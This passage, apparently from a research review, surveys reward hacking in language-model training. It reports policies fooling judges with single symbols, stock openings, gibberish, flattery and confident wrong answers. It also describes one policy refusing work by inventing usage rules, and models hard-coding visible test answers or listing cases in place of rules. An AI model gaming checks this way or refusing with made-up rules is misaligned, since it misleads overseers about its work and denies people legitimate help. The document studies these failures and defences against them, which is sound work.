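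He and colleagues tried the simplest such signal, the model's check of its own work. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The player has to search for the expression but can check it with arithmetic alone. The model wrote solutions to 4,000 puzzles and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether each was correct. The researchers used these judgments as the reward. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the policy learned to produce responses that the check wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while true performance rose throughout. Rewarding low entropy on the same task worked much less well.

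He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, but the model being trained produces the verdicts, so the reward provides no external grounding in the strict sense. A calculator would have checked the same expressions without error. The result shows that a model can sometimes learn from its own checks when checking is much easier than solving, though the quality of the checker still mattered. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned only with the more detailed prompt.

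## Meaningless text that language-model judges accept

A program that compares a model's answer with the correct one almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Nearly every answer the checkers accepted was right. But the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and the two that parse mathematical notation rejected 7% to 8%. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. On general science questions, the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the right answers.

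Developers add a language model as a judge because it can usually tell that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang and colleagues used theirs to mark only the answers that a checking program had rejected. With a small DeepSeek model as the judge, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% with the program alone. The judge recovers right answers, but the program can no longer stop a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The reward is therefore only as reliable as the judge, even though the loop is externally grounded in an answer key.

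### How a trigger spreads

Some judges accept text that makes no attempt at the question, such as a single bracket. Text that gets accepted this way on many different questions is called a trigger. The policy can produce triggers without searching for them, because its responses are sampled at random and are occasionally odd. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions at every step. At that rate, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 0.8 times per step, or more than 350 times in 450 steps.

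Training should make triggers common first on hard questions, where the policy has few other ways to earn reward. Suppose a trigger starts at a probability of 0.01%, and the policy is the best one under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. On a question that the policy never answers correctly, the trigger's probability rises to 69% if the judge accepts no other response. On a question that the policy already gets right half the time, it rises to only 0.02%, because the right answers receive the same boost.

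They can then spread to easier questions, because all questions share the model's parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, demonstrated this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong string for each problem. They varied how many problems shared a wrong string, but kept the number of accepted errors constant. Before training, about 13% of the accepted responses were wrong. Training with GRPO lowered that share by 10 percentage points when every problem had its own wrong string, and raised it by 66 points when all the problems had the same one.

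When the verifier accepts a string on one problem, the string becomes more likely on the others too, and a rejection makes it less likely. As a rough rule, the string gains on the right answer when the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. Li and colleagues planted the wrong strings themselves, and their model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the exact threshold may not apply to language models. But the experiment explains why a bracket that the verifier accepts on almost every problem is more dangerous than the same number of unrelated verifier mistakes.

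### The judge that got better and then failed

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on about 20,000 of its own responses, keeping only those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. Among the answers that the program had rejected, the judge then accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

To see whether the policy was exploiting the judge, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, a stronger model, grade the responses as an oracle, a trusted estimate of the true reward. The training reward and the oracle's reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, and the oracle's reward later fell steeply as training collapsed. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, hardly better than training with the program alone. On science questions, the two rewards diverged after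 about 200 steps, and the best checkpoint scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, down from 36.4% before training.

Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. For a question whose answer was 0.3, the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the judge treated this as the set {0.3}, taking the number from the answer key, and accepted it as correct, reasoning that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. In another case, the judge copied a line of gibberish and declared it equivalent to 2039191 without writing any comparison.

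Training against the same judge without fine-tuning showed no sign of hacking, but that judge could still be fooled. Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of trigger on both versions, using 471 problems. The original judge accepted single symbols 23.6% of the time and random characters 20.8% of the time. The fine-tuned judge accepted symbols more often (29.5%) but random characters less often (10.6%), even though the policy had learned to fool it with random characters. The researchers suggest that their policy was not capable enough to find the original judge's weaknesses. Chance may also have mattered, since the policy has to produce a trigger before training can reward it.

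These average rates also understate the danger. In a comparable run, ordinary answers earned a reward of about 0.5, so a trigger that works 30% of the time would be a poor choice on most questions. The policy presumably found strings that worked more often than those the researchers listed, or used them mainly on questions it couldn't solve.

xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing any reasoning, did much better. It accepted only 0.4% of the triggers, and when Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's at every checkpoint they reported, up to step 550. They argue that written reasoning gives a trigger more chances to mislead the judge, and that training on a yes-or-no decision teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant text.

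### One word is enough

Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across the same problem by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). In one of their training runs, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only the opening of a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these responses.

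The researchers then tested ten triggers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were opening phrases, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks and two general-subject benchmarks, and the judges had the correct answer to each question. None of the triggers answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

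| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one trigger on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained as a verifier) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (also trained on openings) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

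The highest rate matters more than the average, because training will favor whichever trigger works best. Ordinary accuracy tests do little to reveal the problem. Qwen2.5-72B gave the right verdict on 94.3% of the items in VerifyBench, a standard test for judges, almost the same as GPT-4o's score.

Huang and colleagues found an average rate of only 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, and the wording of the prompt probably accounts for much of the difference from 66.8%. Their standard prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the judge's average rate on the MATH benchmark fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. This fits an explanation in the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that judges tend to solve the question instead of assessing the response. It can't be the full explanation,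 though, because on one of the general benchmarks the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Many answers outside mathematics also can't be marked fairly without the question.

Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts, with mixed results. The average rate fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance, and the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

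Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM, to reject meaningless text by including empty responses in its training data. They started with 160,000 marked answers that an earlier project had used to train Multi-sub RM, then added 20,000 GPT-4o-mini solutions, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled as wrong. None of the ten test triggers appeared among these additions. Master-RM accepted almost no triggers and agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which had already brought the average acceptance rate down from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the truncated solutions eliminated much of the rest.

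Master-RM also helps explain xVerify's resistance. The general-purpose judges in these tests had to answer only yes or no, without written reasoning, and many still failed badly. Training for the task therefore seems to matter at least as much as leaving out the reasoning. The training data matter too, since the judge Huang and colleagues fine-tuned became easier to fool overall.

### Newer judges and larger runs

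The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and later results suggest that better judges reduce the problem without removing it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that marked medical and science answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel of judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the newer GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The policy exploited GPT-OSS-120B less, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this judge had newly credited. That measure covers every kind of judging error, so it is weak evidence about triggers in particular.

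Reward models, which give a score instead of a verdict, provide more direct evidence. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), the reward model ranked first on a leading benchmark scored meaningless text higher on average than GPT-5's answers.

Meta's Gaia2 tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone, and its verifier uses a language model to assess free text such as messages. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (*Gaia2*, 2026) used this verifier as a reward for training. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, the policy learned to fill its message with increasingly complex code-like strings. One task asked which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. The agent's message contained unfinished conditional statements and no name, but the judge accepted it. The researchers added a separate check on message style, the same for every task,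 and saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments.

The exploit in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used readable text. Alibaba's researchers were training a model to predict how a computer environment responds to an agent's actions, for example what a terminal prints after a command. A judge scored each prediction for qualities such as factuality and realism. The model began to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, neither of which made the predictions more accurate.

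The team made three changes to stop praise from raising the reward. They based a tenth of the reward on programs that check the prediction against fixed rules, which praise cannot influence. They instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the environment's output is predictable, so that praise there earns no reward. They also extracted the prediction from its tags before scoring, which keeps any praise in the policy's reasoning out of the judge's input. The extraction cannot remove praise inside the prediction itself, and exact matching does not apply to open-ended text, so praise could still raise part of the reward if it sways the judge.

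### What a filter leaves behind

Developers can look for triggers before training by giving a judge random symbols and stock phrases. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of the published triggers a policy will discover in training. Known triggers are easy to block, but similar phrases may still work. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to "Thought process:" and found that "mental process" fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of grade-school mathematics questions. The tests that Froger and colleagues prepared for their verifier have the same limitation, since they "only catch anticipated behaviors".

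A general rule is better than a list of known triggers. If a program first requires every response to end in a number, "{", "Solution" and most random strings fail before they reach the judge. Such a rule is also a good first repair because triggers work on so many questions. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the wrong string shared by all problems led to higher accuracy than removing errors scattered across problems, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

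The rule checks only the form of a response, so it cannot tell a tidy solution with a wrong final number from a correct one. Suppose the policy can solve 20% of a set of hard questions, and the judge accepts a trigger on 60% of them and a neat but wrong solution on 30%. Without the rule, the trigger earns the most reward. With it, the wrong solution still earns more than an honest attempt. A judge with an answer key can compare the final number with the key, but a reference-free judge, which sees only the question and the response, has to work out the answer itself.

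## Convincing wrong answers that language-model judges accept

Developers use reference-free judges because much of the work they want from language models, such as essays and advice, has no answer key. A model trained against such a judge may learn to make mistakes that the judge overlooks instead of learning to make fewer mistakes.

### Models that mark their own work

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write answers and mark them. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of marking whose marks agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and marked each response out of five. They trained it on these marks by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the best-marked response to a prompt more likely relative to the worst-marked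 one.

After two rounds of this, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model's own judgments agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But its average response more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4's verdicts. The gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

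A language-model judge's marks can drift away from human ones even when no model is being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) took 23 college application essays and had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge. The judge marked an essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. GPT-3.5's marks climbed, while those of human readers using the same criteria levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's marks were less inflated.

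A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay on its own gave marks close to the human ones. The inflation in the judge's marks also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. GPT-3.5 could therefore assess these essays reasonably well, but it gave inflated marks when it shared the author's conversation history.

A model can still improve by marking its own answers. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the number puzzle Countdown, with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. They tried four prompts for the judge, and the policy learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth, which stated the checks most explicitly, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the sums.

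The same model then wrote its own practice integrals and judged its own solutions to them. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, against 42% for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 questions, so the lead is a fifth of a question. The result was more impressive when GPT-4o judged a stronger policy, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. That policy rose from 50% to 67%, even though its judge had scored only 42%. GPT-4o also resisted the kind of exploits that fooled the smaller judge.

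Countdown and integration problems suit self-marking because a judge can evaluate the proposed expression, or differentiate the proposed integral and compare the result with the original function. Word problems have no such shortcut, since the judge more or less has to solve them again.

### A hidden check on word problems

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of training a model on its own grading of its answers to GSM8K word problems. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then, as judge, scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer accepted answers (0.5 or more) over rejected ones. A separate program checked the final answers against the key, but Zhou did not use its results in judging or training.

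Zhou deliberately kept the policy weak by turning off its reasoning mode and making it reply in a fixed format, with a final answer and a trace of its working. With these restrictions, it solved 20.9% of the 1,319 test questions.

Training raised the judge's acceptance rate on test answers from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. With five rounds of training instead of two, acceptance held at around 90% and accuracy was still flat.

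The judge was also the policy, so training might have made it more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 test questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The accepted wrong answers from after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones, with a clean structure and wrong arithmetic.

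In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward.

### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy. Write a for the accuracy, FPR for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR for the share of right answers that it rejects. As a share of all answers, the judge accepts a·(1 − FNR) that are right and (1 − a)·FPR that are wrong. Adding these and subtracting a gives

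gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR

Before training, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of its right ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.507, so the judge was badly wrong from the start. Training widened the gap to 0.735, averaged over three runs. The error rates that Zhou reports after training give 0.716 instead, because they come from a single run.

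Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. The gap can be as large as 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou's results follow this pattern.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, word problems, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
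| Qwen3-8B, word problems, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, word problems, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap can be small even if the judge often accepts wrong answers. When the policy could reason, it gave few wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them after training.

No experiment could break the bound, which Zhou calls falsifiable, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. Zhou also uses a version in which a is the accuracy before training, as in the table. That version can fail because it assumes that training doesn't change accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 33% accuracy on GSM8K, which would cap the gap at 0.67. When the model was trained against a 1-billion-parameter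 OLMo judge, its accuracy fell to 2% while the judge came to accept practically every answer, so the gap reached 0.98.

### Why a panel of judges shares the mistake

One possible remedy is to use several judges from different developers and accept an answer only if all of them accept it. Zhou had other models judge the answers from one of the Qwen3-4B runs but did not use their verdicts for training.

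| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. This was also the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65% after training. Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Call this plausibility s, and let q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) be the chances that each judge accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. If all three rise with s, and the judges otherwise err independently, then

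average of q₁·q₂·q₃ ≥ (average of q₁) · (average of q₂) · (average of q₃)

The right-hand side is what the panel's false-positive rate would be if the judges' errors were independent. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers, and three judges with independent errors would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. The actual rate is 36.5%, because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 72.9%.

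Zhou proved that other ways of combining verdicts, such as a majority vote, have the same weakness as long as an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. Training on the panel's verdict raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had played no part in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found the opposite kind of shared error, in which judges reject right answers. They used strict judges from several laboratories to train models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers in the training data about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training on that vote, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of these capitals that they had known before.

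In their experiments, when a judge rewarded a wrong fact, the policy mostly memorised it for that one question and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions, whereas a preference for a certain form of answer carried over readily. Zhou's policy fooled its judge on test questions it had never trained on, so it had probably learned a way of presenting solutions rather than a set of specific mistakes that the judge accepted.

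Wrong answers that fool one judge vary in how well they fool others. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter judge had little effect on it. Those that had fooled judges with 3 or 7 billion parameters raised its false-positive rate by 7% to 36% of the gap between its usual level and 100%, though some of these answers were actually correct and the checking program had misread them. A panel of judges may therefore stop many of the mistakes that fool a weak judge, but Zhou's results give little reason to rely on a panel.

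### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem before scoring the answer and to reject the answer when in doubt. On the set of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

A stricter procedure worked far better. The judge had to write its own answer before making any comparison, and it could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The policy's answer stayed in the prompt. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, which is about one accepted wrong answer in this small set, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. With the same rule, a Llama judge accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. Hiding the policy's answer gave a false-positive rate of about 1% on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

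A judge that follows this rule accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If the policy's answer has no influence on the judge's own solution, then

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy)

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so if it solved each problem independently before judging, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers, despite instructions to solve the problem first, cannot have solved the problems independently.

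Zhou attributes the failure to anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge toward it. How much the judge can reason may also matter. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to return only two scores and an explanation, which left it little room to solve the problem itself. In later runs with Google's Gemma, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

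Zhou then used this blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The repair prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

Zhou repeated the original loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance did not rise, so a developer who ran the loop only once might have concluded that it was safe. When the judge was Qwen3-4B, which solved the problems blind, acceptance stayed almost equal to accuracy in all three runs with this judge.

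In the three hacked Gemma runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit also rose, from 14% to more than 40%, so some of the accepted answers may have been unfinished rather than convincing. Wang found that a small Qwen3 judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that the length limit had cut off.

The repair had less favorable results in programming. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning switched on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Zhou then ran hidden tests on the program the judge rated highest. Picking the best of 16 involves no training, but like training, it favors wrong programs that the judge accepts. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap was 20 percentage points for a single program and 59 points for the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

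An 8-billion-parameter judge reduced the best-of-16 gap to 38 points, and having it commit to its own solution before judging reduced the gap further, to 23. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, committing first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Prompt wording mattered even more for some judges. On the same programs, a Llama judge had a gap of −11 points with a strict prompt and +72 with a lenient one.

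### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou's main experiment gave the judge an unusual advantage. The policy and the judge were the same model, but the policy solved about 20% of the problems without reasoning, while the judge solved 93% when it reasoned. A developer with such a judge could train the policy directly on the judge's answers. Self-improvement loops are harder when the policy is about as capable as its judge, or more capable.

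Models can also hack judges when they write out their reasoning. Wang used GRPO to train two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against frozen judges. Both models wrote out their solutions, and their accuracy started at 33% and 61%, respectively. The acceptance rate rose in all 11 policy–judge pairs for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5 points. The smaller model still showed no clear gain, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges.

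The mistakes were ordinary. In one accepted solution, the policy correctly worked out how many pictures each of three children had drawn, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge that accepted it, Qwen2.5-7B, was the most resistant of those Wang tested. With the smaller policy, its false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%, compared with a rise from 27% to 89% for a similar-sized OLMo judge. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. All of these judges had to answer yes or no without written reasoning, so stronger judging procedures might have done better.

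Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a policy that becomes more accurate than its judge. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 66% of a set of competition problems. The policy, based on the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and could reason freely. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. Training on the true answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. A judge without reference answers can thus improve a capable policy's accuracy before the policy starts to exploit the judge.

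Kenton and colleagues also tried adding a critic, which earns reward by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong. The same model learned both roles. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. The critic needed a word limit, because without one its critiques grew longer and it won almost every case, whether or not the solution was right.

A judge acting as a critic can check a solution without finding one itself. Zhou's rule removes this advantage, which was the main reason to expect self-improvement. GPT-4o scored 42% on the integration exam and still helped a policy reach 67%. Under Zhou's rule, it would have rejected right answers to most of the questions because it could not solve them itself. Exact matching also fails when a problem has several right answers. In Countdown, (7 × 3) − 2 and (2 × 7) + 5 both make 19, but a judge that had committed to one would reject the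 other.

The advantage may be modest in practice. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that how well a model judges is closely related to how well it reasons, especially in mathematics and coding. A judge may therefore do badly on problems it could not solve, even when it does not have to solve them first.

If the judge is a copy of the policy and reasons as well as it does, making the judge answer first has the same weakness as voting. The judge's answer is just another sample from the policy, so the policy's most frequent answer gets the most reward, even if it is wrong. Zhou accepts that this fix depends on the judge and the policy making largely different mistakes.

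Essays and advice have no final answer to commit to, but developers can let the judge reason at length before it gives a mark. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this is not enough. They trained small judges to imitate the marks of a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against the small judges. When the small judges did not reason, their marks rose while the larger model's eventually fell, which is the usual pattern. Policies trained against judges that reasoned also earned very high marks from the larger model.

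An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy learned to score well with language-model judges by refusing to do the work. It said that the request broke the usage rules, invented a rule to fit the request, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. This succeeded even though the judges' instructions included a rule against responses designed to win high marks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

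## Gaps in rule-based checkers and test suites

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of a judge by letting a program decide the reward. Polished wording does not affect a program that runs code or compares two numbers. But the program enforces only the requirements that someone has written into it, so a response that meets those earns the full reward even if it neglects the rest of the task. Training favors such responses most when the unchecked requirement is the difficult part of the task.

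### Three tests for a sorting program

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the reward is 1 if the function passes three tests printed in the prompt.

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, 4] | [4, 5] |
| [7, 7, 0] | [0, 7, 7] |

The policy can write a function that stores these three answers and returns any other list unchanged. This function earns the same reward as a real sorting function, so training does not favor the real one. Adding a fourth visible test would not fix this, because the policy could store that answer too.

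A property test is harder to pass. It generates random inputs and checks conditions that every correct output must meet. For sorting, two conditions are enough: no number in the output is larger than the next one, and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A random list of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 chance of already being in order, so the function with the stored answers has a 1 in 14,400 chance of passing the test on two such lists.

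A checker for a sorting function needs to test both that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. If it tests only the order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. If it tests only the numbers, a function that returns its input unchanged passes. A checker that tests both but ignores how often each number occurs would pass a function that sorts the list and deletes duplicates. Even a checker that tests both conditions fully doesn't measure speed, so it would pass a function that shuffles the list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different numbers.

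Sorting is an easy case because two conditions completely define a correct output. For most programming tasks, nobody has written such a definition, and the tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

### Lists in place of rules

Language models have used the same trick on tasks that ask for a general rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, including details such as each car's color, and told them which trains go east and which go west. The models had to write a logical rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the usual verifier applies it to the trains instead of comparing it with a reference answer. It accepts any rule that picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones.

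A list of the eastbound trains passes this check without explaining anything. GPT-5 Mini sometimes wrote such a list, stating that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. GPT-5 once wrote a list in the form of a rule, stating that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues tested each response again on a copy of the task in which every train and car had a new name but kept its color and other attributes. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. In the copy, the trains are called t1 and t2. The rule that trains with red cars go east still works, but the statement "train0 goes east" now refers to a train that does not exist. A response that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final output, so it also works on models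 whose weights and reasoning are secret.

Each model answered 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Real rules found, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
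| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The usual verifier would have accepted the shortcuts along with the real rules. Under that verifier, GPT-5 Nano would have solved about 77% of the hardest tasks, more than GPT-5, which solved 50%. About 92% of all shortcuts came in the two harder tiers, where finding a real rule takes the most work. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini found more real rules and took more shortcuts.

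Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained by RLVR, since none of the other models took shortcuts. The comparison is less clear-cut, because GPT-5 Nano alone produced almost three-quarters of the shortcuts, two OLMo-3 models with RLVR training produced none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The OLMo-3.1 result is stronger evidence, because that model had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but more of it.

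A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the verifier that renames the objects. They then scored each copy with both verifiers, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its usual score kept climbing while its score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

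Renaming blocks only the shortcuts that depend on names. A policy could instead describe each eastbound train in full, by the color, length and load of every car, and join the descriptions with "or". Such a rule survives any renaming because it mentions no names, but it still only lists the individual trains. Limiting the rule's length would catch many of these lists, as would testing the rule on trains the model has not seen.

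### Attacking the checker before training

Developers can search for gaps before training by fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many generated inputs to see which it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted typical programming mistakes in three checkers, for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python functions. A tool call is a structured message with which a model asks another program to do something, such as add an event to a calendar. The arithmetic checker took the first number in a response as the answer, whatever came later. The tool-call checker checked that the required fields were present but ignored their contents. The code checker ran only visible tests and accepted a program that printed the expected result instead of returning it.

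Ray then generated wrong responses of known types and repaired each checker one rule at a time.

| Task | Wrong responses accepted at first | Share still accepted after each added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Marked final answer 23%, no contradictory answers 23%, exact number 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Right tool 75%, right values 37%, no extra fields 25%, no duplicate fields 12%, nothing but the call 0% |
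| Code | 55% | Returned values only 26%, hidden tests 0% |

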